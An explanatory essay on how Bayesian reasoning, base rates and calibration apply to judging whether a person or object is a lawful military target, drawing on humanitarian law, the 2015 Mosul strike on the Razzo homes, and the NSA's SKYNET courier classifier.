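# Estimating whether a target is a lawful military objective: Bayesian updating, doubt and calibration in machine decision support

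## What exactly is the machine estimating?

Armed forces increasingly use software to help choose what to attack. The software combines intelligence from many sources, compares each candidate with patterns in earlier cases, and proposes people or objects to strike, often with a score for each. A person then decides, at least formally. "Lawful target" is a legal category, and sensors capture only some of the facts that determine whether a person or building belongs to it, so the score may not be the probability that the candidate is a lawful target, even though it looks like one.

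The category comes from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. This law requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their attacks only against combatants and military objectives.

### Military objectives

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines which objects are military objectives. The United States and Israel, among others, never ratified the protocol, though several later treaties repeat the definition word for word. An object must pass two tests at once. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

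A tank contributes by its nature. A school contributes by use if troops turn it into a barracks, and a hill by location if it commands the only road. Purpose refers to intended future use, as when an army plans to move its staff into a hotel. Attacking the object must also offer an advantage, and a bridge that carried an army's supplies last month may offer none once the front has moved past it. Anything that fails either test is a civilian object.

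Lawyers commonly extend the term "military objective" to people an attacker may lawfully strike. It then covers members of a state's armed forces, except medical and religious personnel and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. It also covers members of organised armed groups that are fighting in the conflict. Everyone else is a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

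The 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets three conditions for direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected persons and objects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The act must also be designed to help one party to the conflict at another's expense. Preparing for such an act, travelling to it and returning from it all count as part of the act.

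Membership of an armed group is harder to determine, because most groups are clandestine and many of their fighters wear no uniform. The ICRC counts as members only people with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. It therefore treats recruiters, financiers and propagandists as civilians, along with people who make or smuggle weapons outside any specific operation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* (2015) is broader, treating members of an armed group as open to attack whether or not they take a direct part in the fighting. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting Non-State "Mixed Groups"* notes that lawyers disagree over whether all members of a group are open to attack even when the group exists solely to fight.

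Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, a commentary on the American manual, finds fault with both the ICRC's test and the manual's approach. The ICRC's test protects people whose work is integral to a group's fighting strength, while logistics and intelligence staff in a state's army have no such protection. The manual lists indicators of membership such as entering the group's safehouses or travelling with its members, but people who live under an armed group's rule may have little choice about either. The commentary still judges the manual's general approach reasonable and mainly criticizes the breadth of the indicators.

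This dispute affects what the software estimates. Suppose the evidence proves that a man raises money for an armed group and does nothing else for it. On the ICRC's reading, the probability that he is a military objective is close to zero. On a broad reading of the manual, it could be high. More surveillance would not narrow the gap, because the disagreement is about the law rather than the facts. Developers who train a classifier on past cases must label those cases under one reading or another, and every score the classifier produces depends on that choice.

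### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In targeting, a decision support system is software that proposes or assesses targets while a human formally makes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that these systems filter and flag information, forecast events such as troop movements, and recommend actions, including the nomination of a target. Earlier systems followed hand-written rules, but the present debate concerns systems that use machine learning to combine large and varied datasets.

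The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from a United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, describes an autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in to perform those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained at a 2026 session that a system still counts if people define a class of targets in advance and the system determines which objects within that class to engage.

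If an autonomous weapon misclassifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision support system causes harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it.

The distinction is not always clear. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the engagement to an operator in manual mode and fires on its own in automatic mode. A human signature also does not prove that the human made the decision. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the view that these systems are benign aids. Drawing on reported Israeli practice, they argue that decision support now plays a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets and can displace people from legally significant decisions. Software that ranks candidates also influences which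 ones are examined, since an analyst with limited time will look at the top of the list.

### Three questions behind one score

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) divides the path from data to attack into stages, including legal qualification, classification and identification.

Legal qualification determines whether an attacker may strike a class of persons or objects, such as all active members of armed group X. Classification determines whether a particular person or object belongs to that class, and identification determines whether the one now in view is the one classified earlier.

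Each can be wrong even when the others are right. Lawyers may wrongly declare a whole class of civilians open to attack. A classifier may wrongly put a civilian into a class that the lawyers defined correctly. Or the file may be accurate, but the attackers may strike the wrong place. During the Kosovo war, for example, attackers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because, Wolf recounts, they mistook it for a different building.

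Established targeting procedures seldom separate classification from identification. Wolf suggests this is because soldiers who meet someone on the battlefield usually need only one of them. If every member of group X is a lawful target, soldiers have to work out whether the person is a member, and the name is irrelevant. If their orders concern one named individual, they have to work out whether the person is that individual. A system that searches records needs both, because it classifies people whose whereabouts may be unknown and somebody must then find them.

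The errors therefore compound. Suppose the person described in a record is a member with probability 0.9, and a later search correctly matches the person in view to that record, also with probability 0.9. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both steps are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability that the person in view is a member is slightly higher, because a stranger mistaken for the target might also be a member. If one stranger in twenty is, the total is 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815. A screen that shows only the classifier's 0.9 overstates the case for attack.

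Neither 0.9 reflects any doubt about legal qualification. Wolf finds few signs that states use software for that step or intend to. People decide beforehand which classes may be attacked, as they would have done with Lavender, an Israeli system reported to have rated residents of Gaza, and the software sorts candidates into those classes. If the lawyers were wrong about the class, even a classifier that made no errors would select civilians.

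### Determinative features and proxies

Wolf separates the features that classification depends on into two kinds. Legally determinative features are the facts that make someone or something a military objective. If a class of people may lawfully be attacked because they transport munitions for an armed group, transporting munitions for that group is the determinative feature. Proxy features only correlate with such facts.

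An attacker may strike enemy soldiers because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is a proxy for that membership. Soldiers remain members when they take the uniform off, and a civilian does not become one by wearing an army-surplus jacket.

Where states make all their combatants wear a uniform and let nobody else wear one, Wolf thinks the remaining doubt about a uniformed person's status is small enough to ignore in practice. Many current conflicts offer no single sign that strong, partly because fighters who mix with civilians avoid displaying one. An attacker can then combine many weak proxies. In Wolf's illustration, which uses ten proxies, a person who shows all ten has a 90% probability of belonging to the target class. With nine, the probability drops to 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it may be 70%. A single feature that strongly suggests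 the person is not in the target class can cut it to 0.1%.

Even with better sensors, these figures would fall short of certainty, because there is doubt both about whether a feature is present and about what its presence means. A camera that recognised uniforms without error would remove only the first doubt, since the wearer could still be a civilian. There is no doubt about what a determinative feature means, but a system can still fail to detect it correctly.

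The correlation is also specific to a particular population and time. Wolf imagines software that learns from data in which the targets come mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians from another. The software may learn to use ethnicity as a proxy for being a target. If someone then uses it where the civilians belong to the same group as the targets, it will tend to flag civilians.

### Status at the moment of attack

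Status means whether a person or object is a military objective, civilian or specially protected. It can change quickly, and the status that matters is the one at the time of attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The weapon then hits a civilian bus, even if every observation in the file is accurate and the score was right when the software computed it. The ICRC considers this risk significantly lower for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, so it wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to them.

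People also change status. A civilian who joins an ambush regains protection after returning from it. A soldier gains protection by surrendering. A member of an armed group regains it by giving up the fighting role, although the attacker may have trouble finding out. Under the American manual, former members are expected to show clearly that they have left, and the passage of time alone is not sufficient evidence. Just Security's commentary warns that forces could strike on outdated intelligence. A probability of status therefore needs a timestamp, and it becomes less reliable as the evidence ages.

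Some of what determines a target's status cannot be observed. Images may show lorries entering a warehouse, and an analyst or a model may estimate the chance that they carry shells. Deciding whether the warehouse makes an "effective contribution" to military action, and whether destroying it today would bring a "definite" advantage, requires judgements about the enemy's operations, the attacker's own plans and the meaning of the treaty's words. A model can estimate the facts on which those judgements rest. It can also predict how earlier analysts would have labelled a similar case, but the probability it gives for a label matches the probability of the status itself only to the extent that the analysts' labels were correct.

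### Probability as a degree of belief

At any given moment, and on a settled reading of the law, a candidate either is a military objective or is not. A probability of 0.8 measures how strongly the available evidence supports one answer, not the degree to which the candidate is a military objective. The scale runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Statisticians call this probability a degree of belief, and Bayesian reasoning is built on it. Two analysts with different information can hold different probabilities about the same candidate without either making a mistake, and each should revise when new evidence arrives. Each analyst's probabilities must still be consistent, so one who gives 0.8 to "military objective" has exactly 0.2 left for all the other possibilities together.

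Probability can also mean a long-run frequency, such as the share of sixes in many rolls of a die. Over many cases, degrees of belief can be compared with frequencies. If an analyst assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of a hundred candidates, and those beliefs are well calibrated, about eighty of the candidates will turn out to be military objectives.

Acting on a degree of belief means turning it into a yes or a no, and either answer can be wrong. A false positive is a civilian or civilian object that the system flags as a military objective. A false negative is a real military objective that it passes over. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Wolf supposes a system that flags only people who show every feature on its list. One in a hundred of those it flags is a civilian, but it misses half of the actual members. If the operator relaxes the rule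 to nine-tenths of the features, the system finds more members and also flags more civilians. (The one in a hundred is a share of the people flagged. The share of all civilians whom the system wrongly flags is a different number, and can be far smaller or larger.)

This kind of calculation does not determine how much confidence is enough. In *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) doubt that any single threshold could do so, and propose assessing the whole situation instead.

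Even certainty that a target is a military objective would not by itself make an attack lawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible. Additional Protocol I gives some military objectives further protection. For example, with narrow exceptions, it prohibits attacks on a dam if the released water may cause severe losses among civilians. Bombing a command post in the basement of an apartment block in the evening, when the families upstairs are at home, may be a crime even if the probability that the post is a military objective is 0.99.

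## How does Bayes' rule turn an observation into a probability?

Bayes' rule determines how much a degree of belief should change when new evidence arrives. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject appeared in 1764, after his death. To apply the rule, an analyst needs the probability of each possible status of the target before the observation, and the probability of the observation under each status.

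### From conditional probability to the rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Let M stand for "the candidate is a military objective" and E for the evidence, such as a report or an image. The probability of M given E, written P(M | E), has this definition:

P(M | E) = P(M and E) / P(E)

In terms of counts, it is the share of military objectives among all the cases in which E occurs.

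The probability of M given E usually differs from the probability of E given M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in the year 2000. About 1.36 million of the 16.6 million Americans aged 75 or over died that year, so the probability of dying, given that age, was about 8%. Some 2.4 million Americans of all ages died, so the probability of being 75 or over, given death, was 57%. Similarly, even if most fighters in a district carry radios, most people who carry radios there may not be fighters.

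Bayes' rule links the two directions. The definition gives two expressions for the probability that M and E are both true: P(M | E) × P(E) and P(E | M) × P(M). They must be equal, and dividing both by P(E) gives the rule:

P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E)

P(M) is the prior, the probability that the candidate is a military objective before considering the observation E, and P(M | E) is the posterior, the probability after considering it. P(E | M) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the candidate is a military objective. P(E) is the overall probability of the observation, whatever the candidate's status. The rule is useful because an analyst seldom knows the posterior directly but may have some idea how often a headquarters or a family home produces a given observation.

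The arithmetic is easier with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Let C stand for "the candidate is civilian", and suppose for now that M and C are the only possibilities. If we write the rule once for M and once for C and divide the first by the second, P(E) cancels:

P(M | E) / P(C | E) = [P(M) / P(C)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | C)]

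The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the candidate is a military objective than if it is civilian. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Only the ratio matters, so an observation that occurs in 80% of military cases and 10% of civilian ones shifts the odds as much as one that occurs in 8% and 1%.

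### A worked example

Suppose the prior probability that a target is military is 0.10. This prior must be based on something other than the evidence being evaluated. A report then arrives, and reports of its kind occur in 80% of military cases and 10% of civilian cases, so the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 8 gives odds of 8/9. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 8/17, or about 0.47.

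Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such candidates, 100 are military objectives and 900 are civilian. The report occurs for 80 of the military objectives and 90 of the civilian candidates, so 80 of the 170 candidates with a report, or 47%, are military objectives. Although the report is eight times as likely for a military objective as for a civilian candidate, a candidate with a report is still more likely to be civilian.

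A second report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If it is independent of the first, the odds become 8/9 × 4 = 32/9 and the probability rises to 0.78. (If the second source is only repeating the first, its report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.47.) The next observation is four times as probable if the candidate is civilian, so its likelihood ratio is 0.25. This returns the odds to 8/9 and the probability to 0.47.

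The order of the observations does not affect the final probability. If the observation favouring civilian status had come first, the probability would have gone from 0.10 to 0.03, then to 0.18 and finally to 0.47. An analyst whose conclusion depends on the order in which the same items arrived is not following Bayes' rule.

The absence of a report is also evidence. If the first report had not arrived, the probability would have fallen from 0.10 to about 0.024, because only 20% of military cases produce no such report, compared with 90% of civilian ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.22.

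Intelligence analysts tried this method during the Cold War. Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA declassified in 1994, describes experiments in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence. A machine stored the current odds and multiplied them by that ratio. If analysts thought a troop deployment twice as likely when war was imminent as when it was not, they entered 2. The method appealed because research suggested that people judge single items of evidence better than they combine many. Critics objected that no two analysts would choose the same number. Supporters replied that analysts using ordinary methods disagree just as much, but their disagreement is harder to see.

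### More than two possibilities

So far the candidate has been either military or civilian, but the law also has a category for targets under special protection. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is neither civilian nor specially protected. An army's field hospital, for example, has special protection even though soldiers run it, and from the air it can look much like a lawful target.

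With three hypotheses, the analyst multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides each product by the sum of the three products. The table shows this calculation for an invented building where military vehicles arrive at all hours. "Civilian" here means civilian without special protection, so the categories do not overlap.

| | Military objective | Civilian | Specially protected |
|---|---|---|---|
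| Prior | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of the observation | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Posterior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Posterior with the third hypothesis left out | 0.67 | 0.33 | – |

If the analyst forgets to include field hospitals as a hypothesis, the probability of a military objective comes out at 0.67 instead of 0.40. The odds of "military objective" against "civilian" are correctly 2 to 1 either way, because the odds form of Bayes' rule holds for any pair of hypotheses. The error comes from dividing all the probability between those two. Omitting any hypothesis that would explain the evidence inflates the probabilities of those that remain.

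A system with only two categories, "military" and "not military", can still give the correct posterior if the second category contains everything else and its likelihood is an average over its components, weighted by how common each one is. In the example, that average is 0.12 / 0.90, or about 0.13, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and the posterior is again 0.40. If a developer instead estimates the likelihood for "not military" from ordinary homes alone, it falls to 0.05, the ratio rises to 16, and the posterior rises to 0.64.

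Broad categories cause a further difficulty, which Zlotnick illustrates with a big power that threatens a small neighbour and finally invades it. Suppose an analyst is estimating the odds of invasion against "no invasion", which covers both peaceful relations and heavy pressure short of war. By the time troops move to the border, earlier threats have nearly ruled out peaceful relations. Heavy pressure, the remaining form of "no invasion", would also bring troops to the border, so the movements have a likelihood ratio of about 1, even though they look like strong evidence in hindsight.

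The same thing happens in the hospital example. After the first observation, two-thirds of the remaining "not military" probability belongs to the field hospital. If an independent observation of the same kind follows, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, down from 6 for the first, and the posterior rises from 0.40 to 0.49. Further observations of military traffic would bring the posterior closer to 0.50 but never above it, because a field hospital would produce them just as often. To distinguish the two, the analyst needs an observation that a hospital and a lawful target would produce at different rates.

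### The Razzo homes

In the early hours of 21 September 2015, aircraft of the American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) destroyed two neighbouring villas in Mosul, Iraq, where the brothers Basim and Mohannad Razzo lived with their families. The attack killed Mohannad, his son Najib, and Basim's wife Mayada and daughter Tuqa. Basim survived with serious injuries. The coalition had believed the villas were an ISIS headquarters.

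In *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Khan and Gopal describe the coalition's internal investigation, part of which they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The initial suspicion came from intelligence reports, the latest from August, that ISIS was using a building next to the villas. Because a single road served the site, someone judged that the buildings might be connected. Khan and Gopal suggest that the source had confused the villas with a former American-Iraqi coordination centre, which ISIS had occupied briefly and long since abandoned.

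A drone then filmed the villas for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed no women or children, but it did show unarmed men opening the gate for arriving cars, which the investigators interpreted as "access control". They conceded that nobody had seen any "overtly nefarious activity", but wrote that the footage fitted the description of the target.

In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the legal scholar Adil Haque objects that footage of unarmed men opening a gate is as consistent with a home as with a headquarters. Suppose that 90% of headquarters would produce such footage, and so would 90% of family homes that receive visitors. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so under Bayes' rule the footage leaves the probability that the building is a headquarters unchanged. An analyst who considers only the figure for headquarters will feel that the footage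 has confirmed the suspicion.

The absence of women and children might have meant more in another city. Under ISIS rule, as Khan and Gopal point out, women rarely left the house for fear of the religious police, and the drone filmed mostly in the afternoon heat. Suppose 95% of headquarters would show no women in 95 minutes of film. If half of family homes in a peaceful city would also show none, the likelihood ratio is 1.9. If 90% of homes in occupied Mosul would show none, the ratio is under 1.1. The weight of the same footage therefore depends on what ordinary life looks like in that place at that time of day.

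The drone also saw no weapons. If weapons are sometimes visible at headquarters and hardly ever at homes, this should have lowered the probability of a headquarters a little. The investigators wrote that the absence of weapons was not unusual, because ISIS avoids displaying them at its headquarters and safe houses. That may well be true. If so, the likelihood of seeing no weapons at a headquarters is almost 1. But it is also almost 1 at a family home, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the observation should leave the probability almost unchanged.

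The posteriors that an observation could produce, weighted by their chances, must average to the prior. In the worked example, the first report had a 17% chance of arriving and raising the probability to 0.47, and an 83% chance of not arriving and lowering it to 0.024. The weighted average is 0.10, which is the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this rule among the direct consequences of the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any evidence. If one result of a surveillance flight would raise the estimate, some other possible result must lower it. If an analyst would take visible weapons as a sign of a headquarters, and their absence as a sign of a careful headquarters, no result could lower the estimate, so neither can properly raise it.

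Haque reads the legal duty to verify a target as a duty to look for evidence that is inconsistent with civilian status. Bayes' rule is less demanding. Few observations rule out civilian status, but evidence can support military status merely by being less probable if the target is civilian than if it is military. The footage did poorly by both standards. It left the case for the attack about as strong as before, so the case still depended on old intelligence about a different building.

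The investigators nevertheless wrote that the footage had provided "a level of confidence" and concluded that the targeting process was sound. They could not check the footage because an equipment error had erased it. Dutch F-16s had carried out the strike, and in a June 2016 report obtained by the monitoring group Airwars, the Dutch defence ministry conceded that the villas may not have been a military target. In 2020 the Netherlands offered Basim Razzo compensation on humanitarian grounds, which AFP's *Dutch to compensate survivor of 2015 Iraq air strike* (2020) put at nearly one million euros.

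People made these inferences, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that software was involved. But a program that scored buildings by their resemblance to known headquarters, without checking how many homes also look like headquarters, would make the same mistake.

### Confirmation bias

Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias, which Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025), Voss, an intelligence officer in the U.S. Air Force Reserve, connects it with the law of targeting and cites the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The strike team mistook an aid worker for an ISIS member about to launch a suicide attack, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The team had told the officer who authorised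 the strike that it was "beyond reasonably certain" it had the right vehicle. The Air Force's inspector general later named confirmation bias as one of the causes.

Investigators can reach that diagnosis too easily once they know the outcome. Bayes' rule helps because it can be used to identify errors that an outsider could have found beforehand. One is to estimate how well the evidence fits the favoured hypothesis without asking how well it fits the alternative, as in Mosul. Another is to let the prior influence the likelihood. Suppose an analyst gives a candidate a 0.80 probability of being a fighter, or odds of 4 to 1, and then watches footage that is equally probable either way. Expecting to see a fighter, the analyst judges the footage twice as probable for a fighter. The odds become 8 to 1 and the probability 0.89. After two more such films, judged the same way, the probability is 0.97.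 The films provided no evidence either way, and the analyst has counted the original suspicion four times, once as the prior and once with each film.

Doubts about a source can have the same effect. Zlotnick's example is an analyst in 1962 who disbelieves Cuban refugees' reports of missiles near Havana because it would be foolish of the Soviet Union to send any. Some scepticism about a surprising report is justified, but the low prior already accounts for it. Marking down the refugees' reliability for the same reason counts the scepticism twice.

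Voss also describes a "best guess" habit, in which analysts either completely accept or completely reject information of uncertain accuracy. Suppose, in the worked example, that there is a 70% chance that the first report's source is reliable, and that an unreliable source would send such a report half the time whatever the candidate's status. The report's likelihood is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 for a military objective and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22 for a civilian. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 3.2, and the posterior from 0.47 to 0.26. An analyst who accepts the report completely because the source is "probably fine" will still use 0.47.

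Knowing about these biases does little to prevent them, according to the research Voss cites. Voss recommends, among other practices, working out what else the target could be, given the same intelligence, and then collecting evidence that would support or refute those alternatives. This makes the analyst estimate how likely the same intelligence would be if the target were something else, which confirmation bias leaves out. It also directs the next surveillance flight towards observations whose likelihood ratio is far from 1. In Mosul, that could have meant filming at times of day when a family would be outdoors. Haque found nothing in the coalition's report to suggest that more surveillance was impracticable.

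Intelligence agencies have a formal version of this advice, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list every hypothesis, rate each item of evidence against each one, and choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom had received training in it. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 traits was in it. When the traits were treated as independent, Bayes' rule gave the correct tribe a probability of 46%.

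Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the correct tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer, which is not much better than guessing. The training did make analysts more likely to consider which traits distinguished between the tribes, with 20 trained analysts doing so compared with eight untrained. Most people in both groups weighed evidence for and against each tribe, so confirmation bias was far from universal. But weighing evidence was easier in this task than it is in the field, because the analysts could look up how common each trait was in every tribe. In Mosul, someone would first have had to find out what a family home looks like in drone footage. The method also gives no guidance on how common each hypothesis was to begin with, and only three of the trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, against 13 of the untrained.

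## Where does the starting probability come from?

The tribe sizes that most of the trained analysts ignored were base rates. In targeting, the base rate is the share of military objectives in the population from which a system draws its candidates, and the prior usually comes from it. If that share is small, even a detector that rarely errs can produce mostly false alarms.

### Armoured vehicles and school buses

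In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In tests it recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them. The drone is an autonomous weapon, but the arithmetic is the same for software that only recommends targets.

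Besides the two figures, we need to know how many buses and armoured vehicles the drone meets to work out how many of the flagged vehicles are buses. Trumbull does not give those numbers, so the table uses invented ones, with 100 armoured vehicles in every row.

| School buses met | Armoured vehicles flagged | Buses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 10 | 91% |
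| 2,000 | 99 | 200 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

The drone has the same error rates in all three rows. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9, so most flags are wrong once there are more than about ten buses to each armoured vehicle. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because with 2,000 buses the drone still classifies 90% of all vehicles correctly. A drone that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

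People who hear that a system is "99% accurate" tend to assume that about 99% of its flags are right. This mistake is called base-rate neglect, and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous.

Trumbull suggests that the operator could send the drone out only at night and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park. These limits would change the mix of vehicles in the drone's path without changing the detector. If they kept 95% of the buses out of its path, the ratio of buses to armoured vehicles would fall from 20:1 to 1:1, and the share of correct flags would rise from 33% to 91%. Engineers would have to cut the software's error rate on buses from 10% to 0.5% to achieve the same improvement. The calculation assumes that the test results still hold in the dark, which somebody would have to check. Flying at night would also protect children more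 than buses, which are still civilian objects when empty.

### Two error rates with one name

The 10% in this example is a false positive rate, the share of civilian objects that the system wrongly flags. The share of flags that are wrong is 9% in the first row of the table and 67% in the second. Testers can measure the false positive rate on buses without knowing anything about the battlefield, but the share of flags that are wrong depends on the mix of vehicles where an army uses the system.

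Legal writing sometimes uses one phrase for both the false positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong. Wolf first defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which a method wrongly classifies non-targets as targets, which is the false positive rate. Later in the same article, Wolf uses the phrase for the share of flags that are wrong, giving it as 1 in 100 for an imagined system that flags only people who show every feature on its list.

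Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents are fighters, and a system with an error rate of 1 in 100 finds half of them. If the error rate is the share of flags that are wrong, the system flags 500 fighters and about five civilians. If it is the false positive rate, meaning the share of civilians who are flagged, the system flags 500 fighters and 990 civilians, and about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

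The ambiguity can distort a legal judgement. Wolf decides whether a precaution is feasible, and so required, by weighing the civilians it would spare against the military burden it would impose. On this reasoning, halving an error rate of two in ten brings a large benefit, but halving a rate of 1 in 100 brings much less and may not justify the burden. In the invented city, halving a false positive rate of 1 in 100 would spare 495 people, whereas halving the share of flags that are wrong from 1 in 100 would spare two or three. A commander who hears only that "the false positive rate is 1%" cannot tell which of the two rates is meant.

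### SKYNET

A well-known public argument about base rates concerned SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program. The leaked slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), dated 5 June 2012, describe a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts had phone and SIM numbers for seven known couriers' phones and wanted to find other phones used in a similar way. They computed 80 features, many about travel, from the records of about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) seen in Pakistan. One person may have several selectors, and a family may share one, so the figure is not a count of people.

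To test a classifier, the analysts left out each of the seven pairs in turn, trained on the rest, and checked whether the classifier could tell the omitted pair from randomly chosen Pakistani phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. A simple method, which looked for phones close to the couriers' average, wrongly flagged at least 20% of the random phones at a setting that missed half of the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut this to 0.18%. The rate fell to 0.008% when the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier". The results table is easiest to read in the American Civil Liberties Union's copy of the slides, *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*.

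Both figures are false positive rates. Among 55 million selectors, a rate of 0.18% produces 99,000 false positives and a rate of 0.008% produces 4,400. The slides don't include an estimate of how many couriers there were. If 200 of the selectors had belonged to couriers, the better classifier would have found 100 of them and wrongly flagged 4,400 others, so 98% of its flags would have been wrong. For even half of its flags to be right, about 8,800 of the selectors would have had to belong to couriers.

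News reports sometimes confused the figures. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly derived 99,000 from the 0.18% rate, though it described the selectors as users. SiliconANGLE (2016) wrongly attributed the 99,000 to the 0.008% rate, which overstates the better classifier's errors more than twentyfold.

In Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*, the security researcher George Danezis makes the base-rate criticism that a rate as low as 0.18% would still mean branding thousands of innocent people as terrorists. The statistician Patrick Ball argues in the same article that if the NSA tested the model on the records it had used for training, its error rates were "ridiculously optimistic". This objection does not apply to the seven known couriers, since the slides show that the analysts held each one out. It is unclear from the slides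 whether the analysts also used separate sets of random phones for training and testing. The samples were small in any case. In a test on 100,000 random phones, a rate of 0.008% amounts to eight phones.

Gerwitz (2016), in the blog post *Bureaucratic Agency*, called a widely read headline sensationalist for saying that the program "may be killing thousands of innocent people". Gerwitz cited the Guardian's assessment that the approach was "pretty normal" for sifting through data. The slides partly support this criticism. They present the results as preliminary, remark that "much remains", and do not show that anyone was attacked because of a score. Also, if analysts investigate only the 500 highest-scoring selectors, they will have at most 500 false alarms, however many phones the system has searched.

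The NSA's analysts were encouraged that 21 of the selectors in that top 500 were ones the agency had already "tasked", or chosen for surveillance, when a random 500 would have contained fewer than one. The ranking was therefore far better than chance at finding phones that interested the NSA, but this does not show that their owners were couriers, and "courier" is not a legal status.

The analysts thought the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist for Al Jazeera. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, and a reporter who travels to meet such people can look much like a courier in phone records. He later sued the US government, believing the score had put him on a kill list. A judge dismissed his claim in June 2018 because he had not plausibly linked SKYNET to any such list, but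 she let a second plaintiff continue, as Jurecic reports in *Judge Allows "Kill List" Lawsuit to Go Forward* (2018). The slides record one experiment in 2012 and, as Popular Science cautions, do not show what the NSA did with the method afterwards.

### The reference class problem

The NSA's analysts chose which 55 million selectors to search. They left out phones that had been outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They could instead have searched a single border district, which would have given a different share of couriers. Everyone belongs to many groups, each with its own base rate, so the starting probability depends on which group the analysts choose. This is called the reference class problem.

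The table shows how one report, with a likelihood ratio of 8, changes the estimate for a man whom an analyst might place in any of three groups. The shares are invented.

| Reference class | Share who are fighters | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the province | 0.5% | 4% |
| Residents of his street | 10% | 47% |
| People on a list of suspects | 50% | 89% |

No formula determines which row to use. The narrower group is usually the better guide because it takes more of the known facts into account, but it also contains fewer people whose status is known. If the group is narrowed until it contains only the man himself, there are no statistics to use. Groups can also overlap without one containing the other. Suppose the man on the street where 10% are fighters teaches at a school where 0.1% of employees are fighters. The relevant base rate is the share of fighters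 among teachers who live on that street, which is unknown unless somebody has counted them.

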